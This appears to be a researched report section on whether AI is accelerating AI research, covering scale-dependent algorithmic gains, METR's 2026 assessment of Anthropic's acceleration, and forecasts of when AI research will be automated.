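Slower compute growth could also make progress lag, hiding a real speed-up in research. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5 times a year, while training compute in the largest runs grows 5 times a year. Those runs can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips indefinitely. If their growth fell to 2.5 times a year while algorithms kept improving 3 times a year, capability would grow about a quarter more slowly. Algorithmic progress would have to become 63% faster to offset the slowdown.

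### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the algorithmic improvements that mattered most reduce compute by a different proportion for small models than for large ones. This report has so far treated algorithms and compute as separate factors, which assumes that a method that halves the compute for a small model also halves it for a large one.

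They first tried to account for a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, a figure taken from the 2024 study. They trained small transformers, swapped modern components for older ones, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most changes were worth less than a factor of 2. They also tested the changes made since the LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Together, these were worth a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding generous estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested still left the total below 100.

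They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a high error that small models can achieve, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower error that takes much more compute. Extending the two curves to the compute of a large 2023 model, they estimated that switching to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352.

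The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. Developers had followed a 2020 rule that favoured bigger models, until DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that the two should grow equally. By 2023 that correction contributed a factor of 3.7 to the reconstructed gain, and all changes other than the two scale-dependent ones contributed a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

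The size of an algorithmic gain can depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues define *f*(*C*) so that the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old method with compute *C*. If *f* grows with *C*, using more compute increases measured algorithmic progress even if no one invents a new method. They calculate that modern transformers, trained on ever more compute, gain 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM. The same models stay twice as efficient as an earlier kind of transformer, so by that comparison their yearly progress is zero.

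The 63% annual increase implies that the advantage over the LSTM grows roughly with the cube root of compute. A company that stopped scaling up compute would keep its current advantage, but that advantage would stop growing.

This dependence on scale limits what automated researchers can achieve with fixed compute. The factor of 2.6 that doesn't depend on scale comes to about 9% a year over 11 years, which Tadepalli lists among four estimates of efficiency progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is compute. If *T* stays at 100, improving the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but improving them from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more compute.

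Large-scale gains may also be hard to discover without large experiments. The transformer's advantage looked modest on the smallest models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past advances, which found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Reinforcement learning for reasoning would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2. However, Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

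The evidence for scale dependence is limited because it comes from small models. None had more than 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM runs used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the curves. When they varied the gap between the two slopes by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But the slopes might change at larger scales, and the study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or anything discovered after 2023.

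Cunningham and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the pattern, which is that developers may have looked for methods that bring gains at scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If their compute were fixed, they would have a reason to look for other methods, but the historical record can't show how many of those exist.

### Progress at fixed scale

The best evidence that such methods exist comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight chips. The model's size and the data stay the same, so growing compute can't produce the gains. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses the competition's records and earlier reproductions of GPT-2 to estimate that efficiency improved about 1.6 times a year from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 30 times in total. Better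 data and better use of it would multiply the total gain by around 10, raising the rate to about 2.2 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues give a larger figure, a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2, or about 2.5-fold a year.

This progress is also faster than the 2025 study would have predicted. For 2019 to 2023, that study's experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain at this scale, while the speedrun's rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. Gundlach thinks the study probably missed some innovations, though some of the speedrun's tricks may work only on this benchmark or on small models. The pace has recently increased.

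Algorithmic progress does raise capability at fixed scale, but its current rate is low. Suppose the illustrative company, whose effective compute grows 12-fold a year, froze its training compute. If algorithmic progress now multiplies effective compute by 1.6 a year, it would have to become more than five times as fast to keep capability growing at the old pace. If it multiplies effective compute by 2.2 a year, it would have to become about three times as fast.

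Faster progress may come most easily from improving data. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data are the kind automated researchers could find by filtering data in different ways and testing the resulting models. Better practice environments for reinforcement learning might also raise capability without a larger training run. But filtering draws on a finite stock of web text, and nobody outside AI companies knows how far generated data can replace it.

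Ho thinks the dependence on scale makes a software intelligence explosion less likely but still possible, and estimates about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software in a single year.

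## Measured acceleration at Anthropic and across the field

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before, and how much of the change came from AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team called this estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

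### What METR saw and what it could publish

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores covered models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR didn't ask to try those models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

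Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore see benchmark scores and staff opinions, but very little evidence about the stages in between. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

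Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that rivals could have used the missing details, which have commercial value, to speed up their own work.

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Halfway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating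 AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the company was then preparing to sell shares to the public. None of this is a reason to think the central estimate is wrong, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

### How the index gives a figure of 1.9

The public part of the case for acceleration rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The usual test for acceleration fits two straight lines to the scores, joined at a chosen date, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

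With the join at October 2025, METR got a ratio of 1.9, meaning that Anthropic was progressing at roughly twice its earlier pace. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR changed the analysis, in particular the assumed spread of difficulty among the tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

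The assumption about difficulty matters because the index has no natural unit. If a new model passes twenty tests that its predecessor failed, whether it has gained five points or ten depends on how much harder those tests are than the ones the predecessor passed. When few models have scores in between, the data provide little information about the distance, and the estimate depends more on the assumption. Anthropic's tests are also increasingly saturated, which leaves fewer tasks to separate the newest models.

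The ratio also depends on the pace in the earlier period. Suppose the index rose 15 points a year before October 2025 and 28.5 points in the year after, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier period was slow for Anthropic and its normal pace was 18 points a year, the true acceleration would be about 1.6. METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons its estimate could be too high. But the baseline begins in March 2024, around the time the pace of progress on the public index had roughly doubled, so it isn't slow by the standards of earlier years.

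When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of its acceleration was only catching up. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would have artificially raised the earlier scores and hidden part of a real acceleration.

If a rival's model was four points ahead of Anthropic's best in October 2025, that lead would be enough to produce this gap, though it is less than a third of a year's ordinary progress. In the example, Anthropic's best score would have risen about 24 points over the previous 19 months. With the rival's lead included, the best score in the field would have risen at a rate of 17.5 points a year until then and by 24.5 points in the following year, a ratio of 1.4.

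### One larger model or a faster trend

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above the earlier trend. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether the model's size alone explains the jump. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to Capybara, a new tier of models larger than Opus. If Anthropic had used more compute on it than the trend predicted, later models would fall back to a slower pace as compute use returned to normal.

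The same essay raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks, which would make its scores look better than they would on Epoch AI's independent tests. The technology writer Ramez Naam, a sceptic about the size of the jump, used Claude Opus to try to make Mythos Preview's score comparable with public ones. Any such conversion is rough because the internal and public scores overlap very little. The objection is also stronger against a single jump than against a trend. Inflating every Claude model's score by three points would not change the slope, so internal tests would exaggerate the acceleration only if the inflation grew during the year.

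The jump is also too small to explain METR's ratio by itself. Eight months of progress in two adds six months, which would bring a year's progress to 1.5 times the old amount. A ratio of 1.9 would require almost eleven extra months.

Better evidence comes from the models that followed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that with public models alone, one could argue that the pace changed only in a single step at Mythos. The newer internal models don't fit that account, and adding them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with one of its small Haiku models. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. So the larger-model explanation may well be right about Mythos Preview, but it doesn't explain the acceleration over the whole year, unless the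 later models also turn out to be a temporary run above the trend.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted the details. Lorica (2026) calls the 80% figure tentative in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus on the share.

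In interviews, researchers gave different explanations for the speed-up. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. Both could be right about their own teams. When a company hires quickly while giving everyone better agents, it is hard to tell which change produced the extra results.

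If the 80% applies to the increase above the old pace, AI raised the pace from 1 to

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$$

and other changes supplied the rest. With the pooled ratio of 1.4, AI's contribution would bring the pace only to 1.32. So anyone who accepts METR's central figures still has AI speeding up progress by somewhat less than a factor of two.

### From faster models back to faster researchers

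Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, used the overall acceleration to estimate how much algorithmic progress had sped up. Algorithms are only one source of capability growth, so if better software alone doubled the overall pace of progress, the pace of algorithmic progress must have more than doubled. Cotra estimates that it rose by a factor of 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

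Researchers' labour, in turn, is only one input to algorithmic progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, then under a Cobb-Douglas function labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, an uplift of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour than reaching it did. Cotra therefore estimates a labour uplift of about 10 for the present, with wide uncertainty.

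The relation between total growth and algorithmic progress makes it possible to test the first step. If *α* is the acceleration due to AI and *s* is the share of capability growth that comes from algorithms, then algorithmic progress must speed up by

$$m = 1 + \frac{\alpha - 1}{s}$$

and, with equal weights, labour uplift must be *m* squared.

| Acceleration due to AI | Algorithms' share of growth | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift |
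|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 59% | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| 2.0 | 40% | 3.5 | 12 |
| 1.72 (METR's index, 80% AI) | 59% | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.72 | 40% | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 1.32 (all developers, 80% AI) | 59% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1.32 | 40% | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Cotra's range of 4 to 9 is reasonably consistent with Anthropic's own index. The pooled figure requires a lower uplift, about the level that Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code output, which would not be very surprising. If algorithms supplied only 19% of growth, a doubling would require an uplift of nearly 40. Hardly anyone would believe an uplift that large, so either AI caused less of the acceleration or algorithms supply more than 19% of growth at a leading company.

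The square comes from weighting labour and compute equally. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Greenblatt's weights for software progress, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which reduce the top of Cotra's range from 9 to 7.4. If labour and compute are complements, more labour is needed. With equal weights, tripling algorithmic progress would take about 12 times the labour at an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, and no amount of labour would be enough at an elasticity of 0.5.

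The allowance for diminishing returns is the least certain step, and it may be too small. Let *B* be the extra factor by which software has improved because of the faster pace, and *r* the returns to research effort. If doubling research effort doubles the pace at a given level of software quality, the labour needed to keep up the new pace is

$$\left(m \times B^{1/r}\right)^2$$

Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year and now improves 2.5 times as fast. After four months, *B* is about 1.7, and the required uplift is 11 if *r* is 2, close to Cotra's figure, or 19 if *r* is 1. After a full year at the new pace, the required uplift would be 32 if *r* is 2 and about 170 if *r* is 1.

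An uplift of 170 isn't credible. So if the acceleration lasted the whole year and *r* is near 1, extra labour from AI can't have been the only cause. If METR is right that other factors drove much of the change in late 2025, AI would have had to sustain the faster pace for only a few months, which would lower the required uplift. A higher return to research effort or more chips for experiments would also lower it.

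Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is surprisingly close to what Anthropic staff reported in informal Slack polls in October, when they estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12 times on average. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, had guessed that the true uplift was 1.55 when staff reported 4. If staff overestimated by the same factor in October, the true uplift would be about 4.7, which is still within the range of 4 to 9 but well below 10.

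### Chips for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic may have given its researchers many more chips for experiments. Tadepalli argues that when agents make researchers faster, each experiment chip becomes more valuable, so a sensible company buys more of them in proportion. Counting this growth in experiment compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50% and says the result doesn't depend on one particular equation.

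Suppose software progress became 2.5 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's weights, labour would have to rise 5.3-fold if experiment compute stayed fixed. If compute rose by the same factor as labour, each would need to rise only 2.5-fold, and labour would supply 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that 55% leaves AI with 44%.

Whether the other 56% is "not due to AI" depends partly on definition. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still an indirect cause. The distinction matters in practice because acceleration that needs more experiment compute costs more to continue, and a regulator could slow it by limiting that compute, a policy that Tadepalli's result supports. If compute accounts for the other 56%, the acceleration can also be explained by a labour uplift of 2.5 instead of 10, which would be consistent with the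 earlier estimates from code output.

### Anthropic's threshold of two

In its second Risk Report, published in August 2026 and covering February to July, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the comparison was with how fast the work would have gone without AI. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report for security specialists, the company was less confident in that rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

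METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems fair, since the estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, which would be above the threshold.

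In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because a company's research can speed up before its models become dangerous.

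In the week of METR's assessment, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thinks it already has. The threshold is a doubling that is plausibly due to AI, and METR's estimate of about a twofold acceleration, most of it from AI, appears to meet it.

METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate. If Anthropic had a slow stretch in that period, the ratio of the current pace to its fastest rate would be lower. Whether the policy's condition is met also depends on how much of the doubling AI must cause. If AI has to cause all of it, METR's central figures imply a factor of only 1.7 or 1.8. If AI only has to be a plausible main cause, as Cotra's reading suggests, an observed doubling is enough.

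The August statement and the November assessment therefore contradict each other less sharply than the headlines did. Anthropic compared current progress with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with past progress. Without AI, progress might have slowed as ideas got harder to find, or sped up as the company hired more people, so a doubling on one measure doesn't require a doubling on the other.

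### Other developers

The closest comparable measurement for the rest of the field is the pooled ratio of 1.4, but it covers a mixture of companies and doesn't give the acceleration at OpenAI, Google or any other single company. METR's unusual access to unreleased models was at Anthropic, where including those models raised the estimate. If other companies also have internal models well ahead of their public ones, a comparison based on public scores will miss their latest progress. METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks working inside OpenAI, but Bot Mutiny describes that exercise as a test of how well the company monitors its internal agents, not how fast its research is moving.

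Growth averaged across companies can also accelerate when no single company's growth has. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Total growth rose largely because the faster-growing company came to make up more of the total. Capability indices can have the same problem when the lead passes to a developer whose models are improving faster.

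Another approach is to count discoveries instead of comparing test scores. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush at METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. Such records have a natural unit, and a developer can't improve them by tuning a model to a benchmark. But the counts depend on how much people use the models as well as on capability. If security researchers run twice as many agents, they will report more flaws even when the model hasn't changed. The records also lag behind the labs, because a discovery counts only once someone has published it. And companies have good reason to keep their best training methods secret, so the algorithms that matter most to AI research may never appear in public records. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra and its contributions to mathematics.

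### Nearer automation or a self-sustaining loop

METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next twelve months. It wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. A year without such bottlenecks would also be weak evidence about what happens once agents do all the research and labour is many times more plentiful than it is now.

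Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people had drawn from the assessment. Davidson sees strong evidence for the first, that full automation of AI research is nearer than they had thought, and moderate evidence for the second, that progress would keep accelerating after full automation even with a fixed supply of chips.

The case for nearer automation is that AI already speeds up research more than Davidson had expected and is improving faster than he expected. A self-sustaining loop also requires that higher capability bring enough extra research labour, that the labour produce enough extra research effort, and that the effort raise capability enough to start a stronger round.

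Davidson's view changed most on research labour. If METR is right, useful research labour rose very quickly while the index gained only about two years' worth of ordinary progress, which is a lot of extra labour for each point of capability.

The evidence on experiment compute is weaker. A doubling of progress without faster growth in training compute counts against the view that extra labour achieves almost nothing, but a milder bottleneck would have had little visible effect so far. If labour and compute are weighted equally, ten times the labour with no extra experiment compute would raise research effort 3.2-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 2.8-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.83. METR's data can't distinguish between these. Only an elasticity near 0.5, which would limit the gain to 1.8-fold, is hard to reconcile with Cotra's calculation. The assessment also can't show whether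 algorithms would keep improving if training runs stopped growing, because Anthropic's runs kept growing.

Davidson also thinks research effort may raise capability somewhat more than expected, since part of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from progress becoming easier. People who doubt that AI supplied much extra labour need another explanation for the faster progress, and the natural one is that each unit of research now achieves more. That would strengthen a different part of the loop. Davidson allows one alternative explanation, that hiring or experiment compute also sped up, and Tadepalli gives this explanation in an argument published ten days later.

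A rough calculation supports Davidson's caution. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop sustains itself only if each point on the index raises research effort by about 15%, or about 7% if algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Suppose labour uplift rose from 1.5 to 10 during a year in which the index gained 30 points. Each point would then add 6.5% to labour and, with equal weights and fixed experiment compute, about 3% to research effort. If uplift rose only during the last ten points, each of those would add about 10% to research effort, which is between the two thresholds. So even Cotra's high estimate of uplift doesn't establish that the loop would accelerate without more chips.

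Davidson's own conclusion is that it "could still go either way", and that compute bottlenecks remain very plausible.

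## Forecasts of automated AI research and how they have fared

Forecasts of when AI research will be automated have shifted a lot. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, built a model that put the automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Eleven months later, the group expected AI to automate all of AI research in 2027.

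### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts coding and research judgement as separate skills. Both improve with effective compute, and each simulation passes through three stages.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecaster starts from METR's time horizons, guesses how long a horizon an automated coder would need, and works out how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. The simulation then estimates when a leading company will have that much compute. Limits on chips, investment and energy delay the date, while AI's help with research brings it forward.

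An automated coder still needs people to choose its experiments. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do all of the research because its judgement matches that of the best human researcher. The time between these two milestones depends on how good the models' judgement is when coding is automated, how fast it improves afterwards, and how much a shortage of experiment compute limits the benefit of faster coding.

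In the last stage, AI improves itself without human help. Better judgement gets more out of each experiment, but ideas also get harder to find. The forecasters ask whether better judgement alone, with no extra chips, would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *b* times as long as its predecessor, then *n* doublings take

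$$T = d\,\frac{1-b^n}{1-b}$$

The group's earlier model had a *b* of about 0.7, so if the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take 19 months. In the new model's median case, *b* is 1.2, and ten doublings would take 13 years with the same first doubling time, though growth in chips would shorten that. The new model's *b* is below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. The new model combines three estimates: how much more the best researchers learn from an experiment than typical ones do, how fast AI's judgement improves with effective compute, and how fast ideas get harder to find.

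The forecasters run many simulations with parameters drawn from ranges of plausible values, some based on data and the rest on intuition. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, another member of the group, chose parameters that gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. Lifland moved this to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages, with a 10% chance of arrival before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival in 2085 or later. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029.

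The model calculates general capability from research skill, using a conversion that the AI Futures Project describes as very rough. The model's design therefore puts automated research before AI that beats experts at nearly everything, so its results aren't evidence for that order. The gap varies widely between simulations. In some, superintelligence follows the superhuman researcher within months, and in others progress stalls until the company has more chips. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would come within a year of the automated coder and a 60% chance that it would come within three years.

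### A parameter worth 21 years

The forecast date for automated coding depends heavily on whether time horizons grow exponentially or faster. The formula above also shows why, where *d* is now the time the horizon takes to double. In a simplified example, a model has a horizon of 1.5 hours and an automated coder needs one of about three working years, or 6,000 hours, which takes 12 doublings to reach. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months, the total time depends on how long each later doubling takes compared with the one before.

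| Each doubling takes | Time for 12 doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 3.3 years |
| The same time | 5.5 years |
| 10% more time | 9.8 years |

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, reports that changing the corresponding parameter in the AI Futures Model could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Model gives a wider range than the example partly because it measures difficulty in effective compute instead of months. If later doublings need more compute and compute is growing more slowly by then, the two delays compound.

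The argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which no exponential trend reaches. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes could keep working almost indefinitely, so each doubling might be easier than the last. Kwa doesn't dispute that this could happen, but thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate the parameter precisely. Recent data are also inconclusive. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, but Kokotajlo pointed out in December 2025 that progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and that a temporary boost from reinforcement learning could explain both.

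With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, assuming purely exponential growth delayed the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030, so two reasonable fits to the same data gave dates four years apart.

The group has since reduced its dependence on this parameter. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. The second of these assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. If *U*₀ is the speed-up today, *U* is the speed-up an automated coder would give and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

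$$t = d\log_2\frac{U-1}{U_0-1}$$

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder and a doubling time of five months. These estimates put the automated coder 21 months away, in spring 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.04, the lowest value Kokotajlo thought consistent with METR's trial, the date would be spring 2030. If it were 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, the date would be autumn 2027. Very different estimates of the current speed-up therefore change the forecast by less than three years, which is an advantage over forecasts based on time horizons.

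The doubling time is harder to defend. The speed-up reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The AI Futures Project corrected for the later model being unusually far above trend and got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. But the earlier survey had selected heavy users of Claude Code, so the two surveys aren't directly comparable. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who felt progress was slower.

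The revenue forecast assumes that a leading company's revenue rises tenfold with every 15 points on the capability index, and it depends heavily on the period chosen. In December 2025, the group had extrapolated the industry's revenue to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, showed that naively extending a few months of Anthropic's growth would give the same figure in early 2028.

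Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. The methods are less independent than they look, since the same person chose the parameters for each, and the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favored its existing views.

### METR's model with eight parameters

Kwa's own model has eight parameters instead of 33 and drops time horizons altogether. *S* is software efficiency, *C* is compute, *L* is the number of human researchers and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. Software improves at the rate

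$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta}$$

and the automated fraction follows an S-shaped curve:

$$f = \frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{E}{CS}\right)^{v}}$$

The product *CS* is effective compute, *E* is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* is how quickly automation rises with capability. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so each remaining task gets twice as many people at 50% automation as it would with none, and 100 times as many at 99%. The extra labour improves software faster, which raises effective compute and automates more tasks. *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find, as in the growth equation of Chan and colleagues.

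Kwa calls the inputs educated guesses. Kwa assumes that in January 2026, AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks and software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. Kwa also assumes that labour's share of the combined return to labour and compute is between 12% and 35%, that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, and that the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year.

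A rough calculation with the middle of each range shows where the date comes from. Rearranging the second equation gives the growth in effective compute needed to go from 37.5% automation to 99%:

$$\left(\frac{0.99/0.01}{0.375/0.625}\right)^{1/v}$$

With 1/*v* at 2.85, this is about two million. Effective compute was growing 13-fold a year (2.6 times 5), so growth by that factor would take 5.7 years at a constant rate, until autumn 2031. The full simulations, which let growth rates change, give a median of 2032.

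The date is most sensitive to *v* and *β*. Raising *β* to 0.9 delays it only to 2034, and both automation and software improvement would have to be unusually slow to push it past 2036. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model predicts superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That exception is large because the forecast assumes that, for the first three years, staff and compute keep growing at rates few industries have sustained.

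Three of the assumptions are deliberately cautious: capability can't grow faster than exponentially unless its inputs do, AI never quite reaches 100% of the tasks, and doing more of an automated task can't make up for doing too little of one that AI can't do. Even so, research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations. Most of this increase comes from chips. With mid-range values, 99% automation by itself makes software improve only about 2.6 times as fast as it would with no automation, given the same staff and computing power.

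Kwa's model ties research automation to general capability by assumption. Effective compute determines both, so neither can run ahead of the other. The model has no separate variable for research judgement, and it doesn't estimate the gap between automated research and AI that beats experts at nearly everything. Kwa intended it to predict when automation arrives and considers it unsuitable for predicting what follows. Kwa also couldn't test it on the past, because AI did so little research before 2025.

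### Greenblatt's milestones

Greenblatt's forecasts are judgements informed by experience with the models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026, uses Cotra's parity milestone. AI reaches parity in AI research when a leading company would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. People could still be useful after that, so parity is weaker than full automation.

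Greenblatt's median forecast for parity was early 2031, and Cotra's was early 2030. Greenblatt gave parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028, and gave about 26% to a stricter version in which firing everyone would slow research by only about 5%. Shortly before, Greenblatt had given full automation by the end of 2028 a chance of around 15%.

The change was in the models' performance on large software projects that are easy and inexpensive to check. Greenblatt had expected their time horizon on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but found it to be around 20 times as long. In two trials, agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, they made only between a few days' and slightly more than a week's progress, because they chose poor ideas and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Greenblatt thought that their judgement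 was improving substantially more slowly than their general skill as agents. This lag in skill is the main reason these dates were later than the software result alone would suggest.

Greenblatt's median estimate of the time from parity in research to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything was about 1.75 years, but the median dates for the two milestones are about 3.5 years apart. These figures can differ because either reaching parity or the step after it might take a very long time. Suppose two consecutive delays each have a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting ten. Each delay has a median of one year, but their total has a median of 11. Subtracting the first median from the median total gives ten years, although the median second delay is only one year. The same caution applies to gaps calculated from other published medians, including those of the AI Futures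 Project.

### Surveys and Clark's forecast

In a 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) whether growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold. This meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

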